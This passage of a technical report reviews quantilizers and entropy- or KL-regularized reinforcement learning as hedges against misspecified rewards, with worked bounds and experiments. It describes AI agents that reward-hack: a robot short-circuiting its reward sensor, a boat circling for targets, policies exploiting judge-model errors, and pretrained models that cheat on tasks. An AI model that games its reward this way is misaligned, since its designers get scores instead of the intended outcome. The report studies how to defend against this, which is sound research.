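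In all three tasks, the optimizer scored well on the proxy but badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers earned more true reward than it did. But the quantilizers did substantially better than the imitator only in Hopper with q = 0.01. Those with larger q barely improved on the imitator in Hopper, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than it. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is more favourable than the paper's results.

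The theory also failed to predict where quantilization would work. Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball has an upper limit on the unstated reward (the penalty can only subtract), so the guarantee applies only there. Yet quantilization did best in Hopper. Carey says practice may depart from theory because the agent has only a sample of the base distribution and the network only approximates the quantilizer. Small samples probably made both problems worse. The top 1% is about four games in Video Pinball, compared with 38 episodes in Hopper. Lowering q in Video Pinball did not even clearly raise the proxy score.

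Hopper's proxy was also unusually good among the human players, because those who leaned forward more tended to move better. Choosing the episodes with the most lean therefore selected better players, and the proxy failed only when an optimizer pushed it beyond anything people did. Quantilizers are meant for this situation, so the success counts in their favour.

The Hopper result is weaker evidence for randomizing, though, because the agent did not draw its moves at random. For each joint, it took the average of the moves that the network predicted. Averaging makes the policy deterministic and can produce moves that nobody demonstrated. For example, if half the players push a joint forward and half push it back, the agent holds it still. The one clear win over imitation therefore shows the value of learning from well-chosen demonstrations, and the argument about a continuum of actions gives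 no guarantee for the agent that achieved it.

### Drawing among high-reward states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) places the error in particular states. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and a state is corrupt if the two differ. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper proves that if any state may be corrupt in any way, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum. Any useful guarantee therefore needs assumptions about the corruption.

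Their version of a quantilizer wanders until it has visited every state, lists the states whose observed reward is at least δ, picks one of them uniformly at random, goes there and stays. For the guarantee, they assume that

- at most m of the N states are corrupt,
- the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay wherever it likes, and
- high true rewards are common, with at least half the states paying 0.5 or more, at least a tenth paying 0.9 or more, and so on.

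At least (1 − δ)N states then pass the threshold. In the worst case m of those are corrupt and truly worth nothing, while the rest are worth δ, so the average true reward is at least

δ (1 − m / ((1 − δ)N)).

The guarantee is largest at δ = 1 − √(m/N), where it equals (1 − √(m/N))². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent earns at least 0.94 per step, within about 0.06 of the best possible. If 10% are corrupt, the guarantee falls to 0.47. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward and a Bayesian agent that tries to infer the true reward can both have regret close to 1.

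As with the ten plans, randomizing helps here only if the states an optimizer prefers are especially likely to be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that agents outside toy problems usually cannot stay in one state and keep collecting reward. They define a more general agent that does not assume they can, but say it needs too much data and computation to be practical.

Their experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. They compared the quantilizer with two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action. One version took a random action 10% of the time, and the other chose actions by softmax. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. The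 last column shows the expected true reward from choosing uniformly at random among the goal and corrupt tiles.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

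With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizer earned roughly what an even draw would. With one goal tile, it earned less than that, and at δ = 0.8 it barely beat softmax. All three δ thresholds admit the same tiles, so in theory the choice of δ should have made no difference. The results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations from 0.18 to 0.45. This is expected because the agent draws once and stays, so it earns either nearly 0.9 or nearly nothing.

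Softmax Q-learning also chooses actions randomly, but it did badly. Everitt and colleagues explain why with an example in which one action leads to an honest state worth slightly less than 1, and 99 others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A softmax policy over the actions ends up in the corrupt state at least 99% of the time, whatever its inverse temperature. Their quantilizer chooses randomly between the two states instead of among the actions, so it ends up in the corrupt state half the time. But a quantilizer that drew from a uniform distribution over the 100 actions would do no better than softmax. Taylor's bound would not help it, because the base distribution itself leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time.

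They also speculate about a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a lagoon hitting targets and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantilizer that accepted the lower score could probably draw from a wide range of winning policies.

### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with few choices?

Picking one option out of 1,024 takes ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. One objection to quantilizers is that they are effectively perfect optimizers limited to log₂(1/q) bits of output, give or take a constant.

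The argument is that a quantilizer and an optimizer limited to a short output can do about as well as each other. Suppose q = 1/1,024 and a fixed pseudo-random generator draws a list of plans from the base distribution. About one in 1,024 of them belongs to the top 1/1,024, so the first few thousand very likely include one. An optimizer can match the quantilizer by outputting that plan's position in the list, which takes little more than ten bits. Conversely, if a plan that takes ten bits to describe makes up about one in 1,024 of all random plans, the quantilizer's top fraction contains nothing worse than the best ten-bit plan. Safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and mostly found it unsatisfactory, so if the argument is right, quantilizers fail for the same reason.

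The equivalence looks right about performance, but it ignores which actions the bits select among. If the base distribution for a coffee-making humanoid robot is random motor commands, almost every sample leaves the robot twitching on the floor. Getting any coffee would require an extremely small q, and the bound of 1/q would be too large to be useful. If people instead steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 over their attempts always picks a success, provided the score ranks successes first. It uses only two bits of selection, and its expected cost is at most four times theirs. The objection therefore rules out quantilizers over random actions but not quantilizers over trustworthy behaviour, although these improve only modestly on that behaviour.

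Those gains also take a lot of computation. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, describes a quantilizer that samples repeatedly from a model of human behaviour and keeps the best result. It needs about 1/q samples to gain log₂(1/q) bits, so gaining 20 bits takes about a million samples. Jermyn concludes that a larger model is probably a better use of the computing power, and that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more capable. A commenter under the post argues that this is the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that do not imitate at all. The commenter is less concerned about the safety lost by selecting good samples than about the risk that the base distribution was never safe.

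### How to train one

Researchers have no settled method for training a quantilizer. A writer at the research organization Forethought called this "an open problem" in a reply to a reader. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

The easiest way to build a quantilizer is to leave the base model unchanged and select among its outputs. A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* says that anyone who trusts a language model that has had no reinforcement learning could build a quantilizer from it today, but the commenter expects it to perform poorly. For models whose training data include rewards, another commenter, on Jermyn's post, suggests a shortcut of asking the model for behaviour with a reward in the top 5%.

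Prompting a language model can make a quantilizer's guarantee too weak to be useful. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) notes that one can treat a language model as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would have written the prompt. This probability is tiny for a long or unusual prompt. If it is one in a billion, the bound allows the continuation to be up to a billion times as harmful as ordinary human text.

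Another suggestion is to train the policy against a second network that looks for a cost function on which the policy does much worse than the base distribution. Designers could train both by ordinary gradient descent. The guarantee would cover only the cost functions that the second network can learn, whereas Taylor's covers all cost functions.

Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization* is a project plan without experimental results. For agents that act over many steps, it proposes sampling only those of the base policy's trajectories whose total reward reaches a threshold. An abrupt threshold is awkward for learning algorithms, so Kolb replaces it with a smooth curve. In practice, this means capping the total reward near the threshold and then applying a standard algorithm. The agent must keep track of the reward it has already collected, because the cap applies to the total.

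Chance events cause a deeper problem for this plan. Suppose most of the base policy's highest totals come from winning lottery tickets. An agent that copies the high-scoring trajectories will buy tickets, although buying them does not make it luckier. Taylor's quantilizer avoids this by ranking actions by expected score, but Kolb thinks that is infeasible when an algorithm has to break the choice down into individual steps. The plan's standard algorithm includes a correction for the problem, but Kolb expects the correction would need further adjustment.

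*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) presents a working method for language models that comes close to a quantilizer. The method replaces an answer's reward with its quantile, the share of the original model's answers that it beats, and penalizes KL divergence from the original model. The ideal policy for this objective multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor proportional to exp(β × quantile). Since quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest possible density ratio is β/(1 − e^(−β)), which is almost exactly 10 when β = 10. That policy would therefore satisfy nearly the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Its answers would have an average quantile of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the quantilizer, as expected from the optimality theorem.

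## Which reward errors does maximum-entropy reinforcement learning protect against?

Where a quantilizer has a hard cut-off, *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* uses its entropy bonus to spread an agent's choices more gradually. For a single decision, the agent looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(a) r(a) + (1/β) H(π),

where r(a) is the reward for action a.

The solution is a softmax policy. To see why, let Z = Σ exp(β r(a)) and let π\*(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Z. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = (1/β)(log π\*(a) + log Z). Substituting this into the objective turns it into

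(1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π, π\*),

where KL(π, π\*) is the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so the softmax is the unique best policy and its score is (1/β) log Z.

A designer can instead subtract (1/β) times the policy's KL divergence from a base distribution π0. The same steps then give a policy proportional to π0(a) exp(β r(a)). If the base is uniform over n actions, the two objectives differ only by the constant (log n)/β, so they have the same solution. In a task with many steps, the formula applies in each state, with r(a) replaced by the action's long-run value, including later bonuses.

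*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) traces the entropy term to 2008 work by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, which inferred people's rewards from their behaviour. A widely used modern version is soft actor-critic, a 2018 algorithm by Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues that trains neural networks. Designers have mostly wanted the entropy term for exploration and smoother training. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) points out that many papers train a stochastic policy and then evaluate a deterministic version of it. The deterministic version keeps the training benefits but loses the protection against reward errors.

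### The imaginary opponent

The case for the bonus as a hedge comes from rewriting the objective as a game. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, give the fullest account, extending a 2014 analysis of single decisions by Ortega and Lee. The agent commits to a policy. An opponent sees the policy, but not the action it will draw, and subtracts an amount Δr(a) from the reward of each action. A negative Δr(a) raises the reward. The opponent must obey one rule:

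Σ π0(a) exp(β Δr(a)) ≤ 1.

The *robust set* is the set of altered rewards that this rule permits. Brekelmans and colleagues use convex duality, a technique for rewriting a penalty as the result of an optimization, to show that the agent's worst-case reward over this set equals its original reward minus (1/β) times the KL divergence.

For one decision, the proof is short. Let q(a) = π0(a) exp(β Δr(a)). The rule says that the q(a) add up to at most 1, so the opponent is in effect choosing a rival distribution. Since Δr(a) = (1/β) log(q(a)/π0(a)), the agent's average loss is

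Σ π(a) Δr(a) = (1/β) [KL(π, π0) − Σ π(a) log(π(a)/q(a))].

The last sum cannot be negative, and it is zero when q = π. The most the opponent can take is therefore (1/β) KL(π, π0), which is exactly the penalty. To take that much, it sets

Δr(a) = (1/β) log(π(a)/π0(a)),

which cuts the reward of every action that the agent takes more often than the base distribution does, and raises the reward of every action that the agent takes less often. So when a designer trains an agent on reward minus this penalty, the agent is also maximizing its worst-case reward over the robust set.

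### Two rewards, worked through

Suppose there are two actions with rewards 2 and 1, the base policy is uniform and β = 1. The softmax policy takes the better action with probability 0.731 and the worse one with probability 0.269. Against this policy, the opponent lowers the better action's reward by log(0.731/0.5) = 0.38 and raises the worse one's by 0.62. The agent then gets 1.62 whichever action it takes. This change reaches the limit of what the opponent is allowed, because 0.5 × exp(0.38) + 0.5 × exp(−0.62) = 1.

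| Policy | Average under the original rewards | Guaranteed over the robust set |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better action | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Fair coin | 1.50 | 1.50 |

If an agent always takes the better action, the opponent can cut that action's reward by almost log 2, or 0.69, by raising the other action's reward far enough. The softmax policy's average reward is 0.27 lower, but its worst-case reward is 0.31 higher.

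The equal payoffs are typical of an equilibrium in game theory, where a player who randomizes must be indifferent among the actions they use. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that this indifference holds in every state for the best policy under a KL penalty, and use it to check whether training has found that policy. In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove more generally that a policy that is optimal under any of a broad class of penalties is also optimal, with no penalty, for some worst-case reward. In the example, this result does not distinguish the softmax from other policies, since every policy is optimal when both actions have a reward of 1.62.

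The inverse temperature β controls both the size of the robust set and the level of the guarantee:

| β | Chance of the better action | Guaranteed | Opponent's cut to the better reward | Opponent's raise to the worse reward | Limit on a cut to either reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 6.93 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 1.93 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

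A stronger entropy bonus (a lower β) protects against more reward errors but guarantees less reward. At β = 10, the agent nearly maximizes reward and is protected only against tiny cuts to it.

### A harm that nothing offsets

The last column gives the largest cut the rule allows to one reward, which the opponent can approach only by raising the other reward without limit. The opponent cannot cut any reward without raising another. If it raises none, every Δr(a) is zero or more, so every exp(β Δr(a)) is at least 1, and their average stays within the limit of 1 only if every Δr(a) is zero.

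Because exp(x) is never less than 1 + x, the rule also implies that Σ π0(a) Δr(a) ≤ 0. The true objective must therefore be at least as high as the proxy, on average, under the base distribution. Reward hacking usually breaks this condition. For example, an empty model file that passes every check is worth far less than its score, and honest submissions are not worth more than their scores to make up for it. The ten plans from the start of the report also break the condition, because one plan is worth 110 less than its score and the other nine are worth exactly what they score.

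A designer can extend the guarantee to such errors, at a price. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the opponent a budget ε. For one decision with a uniform base, the rule becomes

Σ π0(a) exp(β Δr(a)) ≤ exp(βε),

and the guarantee falls by ε. For the ten plans at β = 1, the budget has to be about 107.7 to cover the flawed plan. The softmax policy's penalized score is 9.2, so the guarantee is about −98.5, hardly better than the −100 that a maximizer gets. At β = 0.01, the necessary budget is 18.3 and the guarantee is about −9.2, but the policy is then almost an even draw.

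At β = 1 the softmax policy averages −16.3, which is much better than the guarantee, because the guarantee must hold for every error that fits the budget, including errors that lower all ten plans by 107.7 each. The density ratio gives a better bound. If the scores differ by at most R, a softmax policy never makes an action more than exp(βR) times as likely as the base does. The ten scores differ by at most 1, so at β = 1 no plan becomes more than 2.72 times as likely, and the expected harm is at most 2.72 times that of an even draw. A quantilizer gives the same kind of protection. The softmax bound weakens as the range of the scores grows, however, and with a range of 10 units at β = 1 it rises to a factor of about 22,000.

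In a task with many steps, the opponent must follow the rule in each state separately. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which the agent earns 5 for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square to the left of the goal, the opponent lowers the reward for moving right and raises the reward for moving up or down, towards the water. It cannot lower the reward for all four moves. If a designer forgets that being in a certain square is harmful whatever the agent does there, correcting the mistake means lowering every reward in that square, so the correction lies outside the set.

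Ashlag and colleagues study a bonus for spreading visits across states, instead of the usual bonus for randomizing actions. The opponent for this bonus chooses its reward changes based on how often the agent visits each state. It can lower every reward in a frequently visited state, as long as it raises rewards in others. They describe the usual bonus as protection against local changes and theirs as protection against global ones. With no budget, either opponent must still raise some rewards to offset the ones it lowers.

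### Does the guarantee cover the original reward?

Eysenbach and Levine proved a similar theorem in 2021 with entropy in place of the KL divergence. For any policy that gives every action some probability, they showed that reward plus entropy equals the policy's worst-case reward when an opponent chooses from a set of altered rewards. The opponent can see where the agent goes before deciding, and it can make large changes in some states and small ones in others, because its limit applies to an average over the states the policy visits. The set of allowed changes therefore depends on the policy, so a designer cannot fully work out which errors the guarantee covers until training has produced a policy.

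They also write that the method is "not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on". The remark comes in a passage about changes to the environment, where they recommend training on a more pessimistic reward. But their plots of reward errors suggest the same, because the original reward lies outside the robust set. An appendix shows that a larger weight on entropy makes this set smaller, which they call somewhat surprising.

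Brekelmans and colleagues dispute both conclusions. They trace them to the missing base distribution in the opponent's rule, which for one decision reads

Σ exp(β Δr(a)) ≤ 1.

With two or more actions, the opponent breaks this rule if it leaves the rewards unchanged, because each action then contributes 1 to the sum. The opponent can only raise rewards. In the two-reward example, the softmax policy's reward plus entropy is log(e² + e), or 2.31, which is more than either original reward. The opponent reaches that figure by raising the better reward by 0.31 and the worse one by 1.31. A guarantee of 2.31 cannot apply to the original rewards, under which the policy's average reward is 1.73.

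Subtracting log 2 from everything converts this account to the one with a uniform base. The guarantee becomes 1.62, the original rewards fall inside the set, and the set grows with the weight on entropy. For general β and n actions, the amount to subtract is (log n)/β, which increases with the weight on entropy. This is why Eysenbach and Levine saw the set shrink.

Both calculations are therefore correct and describe the same policy. The version with a base distribution is more useful to a designer, who wants to know what happens at and near the reward they wrote down. But a larger robust set is not always better. Eysenbach and Levine warn that a policy robust to everything may have to do nothing, and the guarantees in the β table fall as the set grows.

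The size of a robust set of rewards can also overstate how many different mistakes it covers. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, observe that many altered rewards in such sets rank all policies in the same order. For example, if two actions lead to the same next state, adding 0.3 to both rewards changes no decision, because only the difference between them matters. They keep one reward from each group of equivalent rewards and prove that the best worst-case value stays the same. The smaller set makes training against an explicit opponent more efficient, because the opponent no longer searches through changes that have no effect. They report higher returns than other robust methods on a range of benchmarks.

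### Starting from the errors

The derivations so far start with a bonus and work out which errors it covers, but a designer would rather start with the errors, as *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) does. If the reward errors for the actions in a state form a vector of Euclidean length at most c, the matching penalty is c times the Euclidean length of the vector of action probabilities. This penalty also favours randomizing, because spreading probability across actions shortens the probability vector. Other measures of length give other penalties.

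Such a set does include reward cuts that nothing offsets. With rewards of 2 and 1 again and c = 2, always choosing the better action guarantees 0, because the opponent can use its whole allowance on that action. Choosing by a fair coin flip guarantees 0.09. The best policy takes the better action 69% of the time and guarantees 0.18, with the opponent cutting the rewards by 1.82 and 0.82. Randomizing therefore protects against such cuts if the designer can limit their size. But the improvement is small, and if c were a million, the best policy would choose almost evenly between the two actions and guarantee only about −707,000.

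Eysenbach and Levine prove that, for any list of candidate rewards, the best worst-case policy is the maximum-entropy policy for some other reward. They construct that reward from the logarithm of the best worst-case policy's probabilities, so a designer would have to already know that policy. They also offer an approximation that doesn't require knowing it. The approximation considers rewards whose robust sets contain all the candidates and picks the one that gives the highest guarantee.

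They tested it on ten problems, each with five actions and five randomly drawn candidate rewards. On average it achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for a uniform policy and 56% for a policy that maximized the lowest candidate reward for each action. Drawing the candidates at random made the test fairer than taking them from the set defined by the theorem. But the algorithm was given all five candidates, and in practice a designer's difficulty is usually an error that nobody anticipated.

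These exact correspondences also require the opponent to choose its changes in each state independently. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers proxies that must keep a certain correlation with the true reward, which links the errors in different states. This makes the worst case less extreme, because the opponent cannot push every state's reward to its lowest value at once. However, no simple bonus reproduces this worst case, so the designer has to solve or approximate the game directly. Real errors are often linked too, since one careless line in a checker can affect every submission it checks.

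### Searching for an unknown goal

Eysenbach and Levine (2019) describe two problems for which maximum-entropy reinforcement learning could be the right solution. The first is a game against an opponent, where their analysis builds on Grünwald and Dawid's result about maximum entropy. The second is a search for a hidden goal, in which the agent has beliefs about which goal is correct but never observes it, and keeps trying until it succeeds.

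A cookie, say, is in the left jar with probability 0.9 and in the right jar with probability 0.1. An agent that looks in the left jar with probability π(left) on every try needs 1/π(left) tries on average if the cookie is there. Its expected number of tries is

0.9/π(left) + 0.1/π(right).

Suppose an agent believes there is a 90% chance that a cookie is in the left jar and a 10% chance that it is in the right one. If the agent always looks left, it will never find a cookie on the right, so its expected number of tries is infinite. The policy with the fewest expected tries chooses each jar with probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the jar holds the cookie, so it looks left 75% of the time. This takes 1.6 tries on average, while choosing by a fair coin takes 2. Maximum-entropy learning finds this policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of the chance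 that it holds the cookie.

Eysenbach and Levine compare this to a doctor trying treatments for an unknown illness, and suggest that in most practical problems the given reward is only an imperfect belief about the goal. The analysis does not easily apply to reward hacking. The agent uses the same probabilities on every try, so it may look in the same empty jar twice. An agent with a memory would look left and then right, and need only 1.1 tries on average. The analysis also assumes that the agent can try again after a wrong choice, but an agent that hedges against a misspecified objective may not get another try.

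### Tests on changed tasks and changed rewards

Most published experiments change the environment but not the reward. For example, Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot to insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the shift in the hole's position that would most reduce each policy's performance. With small shifts, ordinary and maximum-entropy agents both succeeded nearly 100% of the time. With shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy agent solved the task, and with larger shifts neither did. The ordinary agent always took the same route to the hole, while the maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes.

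This shows that varied behaviour can still succeed when something unexpected happens. But the designers still wanted the peg in the hole, and the reward still measured that, so the test does not involve a misspecified objective. The theory for changed environments is also weaker. Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound on performance, for an agent trained on a more pessimistic reward. Ashlag and colleagues prove that no entropy bonus can exactly reproduce a worst case over changes in how the environment responds to actions.

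The amount of entropy also matters. When Eysenbach and Levine moved a puck partway through a pushing task, only the agent with the largest entropy weight coped with large displacements. But even a large entropy weight may produce the wrong kind of variety. Ashlag and colleagues argue that the usual bonus tends to add noise around a single main route, so an obstacle that blocks the route can stop the agent. In their manipulation task, an agent trained with the bonus for visiting many states often got around such an obstacle.

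For errors in the reward, Eysenbach and Levine used four standard simulated control tasks. They compared soft actor-critic with an algorithm that learns a random policy without an entropy bonus, and with one that trains against an opponent who picks the rewards. Soft actor-critic and the algorithm without a bonus both earned high ordinary reward. Only soft actor-critic earned a high worst-case reward, which the researchers calculated from the theorem as

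r(a) − log π(a).

The average of −log π(a) is the policy's entropy, so this worst-case score is reward plus entropy. Soft actor-critic trains for that sum, apart from the weight on entropy. The experiment confirms the theory's account of what the algorithm optimizes, but provides no evidence about mistakes a designer might make. The five-action tests in the 2019 paper have the same limitation. Maximum-entropy learning reached the best possible worst-case reward in those tests, but the opponent chose from the theorem's robust set.

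Husain and colleagues used errors that do not come from the theorem. They trained soft actor-critic on an altered reward and tested it on the true one over 1,000 episodes:

| Task | Error in the training reward | Effect of the entropy bonus on true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (swing a pole upright and balance it) | About 5 added wherever the true reward was −5 or lower | Some entropy beat none, but a weight of 1 hurt |
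| HalfCheetah (make a two-legged simulated animal run) | About 3 added wherever the true reward was 0 or lower | Some entropy beat none, but a weight of 2.5 hurt |

These tests come closest to a misspecified objective, since the training reward was too high for poor outcomes. But the duality argument does not explain the improvement. Correcting the Pendulum reward means lowering it by about 5 in the bad states without raising it anywhere, so the true reward lies outside the robust set unless the opponent has a budget. Covering any such error would take a budget of about 5 per step, which would lower the guarantee by as much as the error itself. Entropy also helps soft actor-critic explore, and the comparison does not separate that benefit from robustness.

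The errors were also mild. In Pendulum, the altered reward was still highest with the pole upright, so an agent that maximized it perfectly would have done roughly what the designers wanted. The error made mediocre behaviour more attractive, but no exploit scored higher than balancing the pole. A real exploit earns more reward than the intended behaviour, so the softmax formula gives it more probability than any intended action with the same base probability.

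## What should the random choice be drawn from, and how bad may the errors be?

The probability that a softmax policy gives an exploit depends on the exploit's base probability as well as its score. A designer who adds an entropy bonus also chooses a base, but may not notice, because the bonus amounts to a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution. That distribution gives every listed action the same probability, so the result depends on how somebody wrote the list.

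### What "uniform" depends on

Suppose an agent with an entropy bonus has two actions, A and B, with equal scores, so it takes each half the time. If an engineer splits B into two variants with the same effect and score, such as a command with and without a trailing space, the agent takes each of the three options a third of the time, and B's total share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. In general, listing an action m times changes its share as much as adding (log m)/β to its score. At β = 1, listing it a hundred times has the same effect as adding 4.6 points. The bonus therefore favours cheating when there are more ways to write a cheat than an honest solution.

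With continuous actions, the meaning of "uniform" depends on how the action is measured. A driver covering 100 km at a constant speed between 10 and 100 km/h has a 50% chance of exceeding 55 km/h if all speeds are equally likely, but a 9% chance if all journey times are equally likely.

A base distribution taken from human or model behaviour avoids this problem. If people choose B half the time, its two variants split that half, and B's total stays the same under a KL penalty. A designer can also get evidence about harm by checking how often people's work goes wrong. But the agent inherits the faults of whoever supplied the behaviour. If a pretrained model already cheats on 10% of some kind of task, a policy that can make any action ten times as likely can cheat every time.

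### Three bounds on expected harm

Even with a good base, a designer has to decide how to measure the distance from it. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm from action a, μ the base's average harm, and ρ(a) the density ratio.

If the density ratio ρ never exceeds M, the quantilizer's bound applies, and expected harm is at most Mμ, where μ is the base's average harm. The designer therefore needs to know only μ.

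The *chi-squared divergence*, written χ², is the average under the base of (ρ − 1)². The policy's expected harm exceeds μ by

Σ π0(a) (ρ(a) − 1)(c(a) − μ) ≤ √(χ² × variance of c under π0).

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which limits the average of a product by the typical sizes of its two factors. A designer who limits χ² therefore needs to know the variance of the harm as well as its average. Rare, extreme harms affect the variance much more than they affect the average.

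A limit on KL divergence requires more still. For any t > 0, let q(a) be proportional to π0(a) exp(t c(a)). Since KL(π, q) cannot be negative, expanding it gives

expected harm ≤ (1/t) [KL(π, π0) + log Σ π0(a) exp(t c(a))].

The last sum is an *exponential moment* of the harm. A harm of 1,000 enters it as exp(1,000t), so even a very rare harm can dominate the sum. If the sum is infinite for every t, the bound gives no guarantee.

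To see how weak a limit on KL can be, consider an action that the base takes one time in a billion. Raising its probability to 1% costs

0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.15 nats,

less than half of what it costs to turn a fair coin into a 90/10 choice. The density ratio is ten million, but KL counts only its logarithm, about 16, and only for the 1% of the time that the policy takes the action. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would hold the same action to one in 100 million.

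The quantilizer's own KL divergence from the base can be as large as log 10, or 2.30 nats, and its χ² can be as large as 9. If the designer set those numbers as limits in place of the cap, the rare action could become much more common. Suppose it does a million units of harm:

| Limit on the policy | Highest probability of the rare action | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |
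| χ² at most 9 | about 1 in 10,500 | about 95 |
| KL at most 2.30 nats | about 13% | about 130,000 |

Designers usually subtract a penalty instead of setting a limit, but KL and χ² differ in a similar way. If ordinary answers all score about the same, then under a KL penalty of weight 1/β, a one-in-a-billion answer reaches a probability of 1% once it scores 16.1/β more than they do. Under a penalty of (λ/2)χ², an answer's probability relative to the base distribution grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially, so the same answer would have to score about ten million times λ more.

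Errors this rare are hard to find by checking samples from the base model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a case in which a judge model rewards a small set of bad answers. Suppose the base model gives a bad answer one time in a thousand. The judge correctly scores good answers 0, but it scores bad answers 1 when they are worth −1. Its average squared error on the base model's answers is only 0.004, and there is about a 90% chance that a hundred samples will contain no bad answers. Yet the ideal KL-penalized policy at β = 10 gives a bad answer 96% of the time.

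They propose having experts label answers sampled from a different distribution, which they call the envelope. It gives extra weight to any answer that training might favour if the judge were wrong by a limited amount. Suppose there are 100 kinds of bad answer and each label corrects the judge on only one kind. By their theorem, about 1,500 labels from the envelope are enough to correct the judge on all 100 kinds with 95% probability. With 71,000 labels from the base model, there is the same probability that the trained policy would still give bad answers at least 73% of the time. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with base-model samples did not. The method assumes that the designer can put a limit on the judge's errors.

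### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty is enough. The paper defines the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential decay, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

Their first theorem covers a heavy-tailed reward. However high an average reward one asks for, and however small a KL divergence one allows, some policy achieves both. To construct it, they choose a high threshold T and raise the probability of exceeding it to k/T. This adds roughly k or more to the average reward. The table shows what it costs to add at least 10, first when the chance of exceeding T is T⁻³ and then when it is exp(−T):

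| Tail of the reward | Threshold T | New probability of exceeding T | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, T⁻³ | 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| Heavy, T⁻³ | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |
| Light, exp(−T) | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 |
| Light, exp(−T) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 |

When the errors are heavy-tailed, the KL penalty falls towards zero as the threshold rises. The policy then acts like the base policy almost all the time and gets its reward from very rare, enormous errors. If the true value is light-tailed, its average ends up no higher than under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*.

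If the true value V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the designer weakens the KL penalty.

They prove a similar pair of results for an agent that draws at random from everything scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. As the threshold rises, the average true value grows without limit if the errors have light enough tails, but falls back to the base's average if the tails are heavy enough, because a high score is then usually the result of one huge error. For example, suppose true values are standard normal, and one plan in a thousand has an error of 100 while the rest have none. The average true value is 1.74 for a draw from the top 10% and 2.43 for a draw from the top 1%, but 0 for a draw from the top 0.1%, which contains only plans with the error. The quantilizer's bound on harm still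 holds when the errors have heavy tails, but it may lose its gains in true value.

A *reward model* is a network trained to predict how people would rate an answer. To see which kind of error real reward models have, Kwa and colleagues examined a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one, Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward, which is little for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and both reward models date from 2023.

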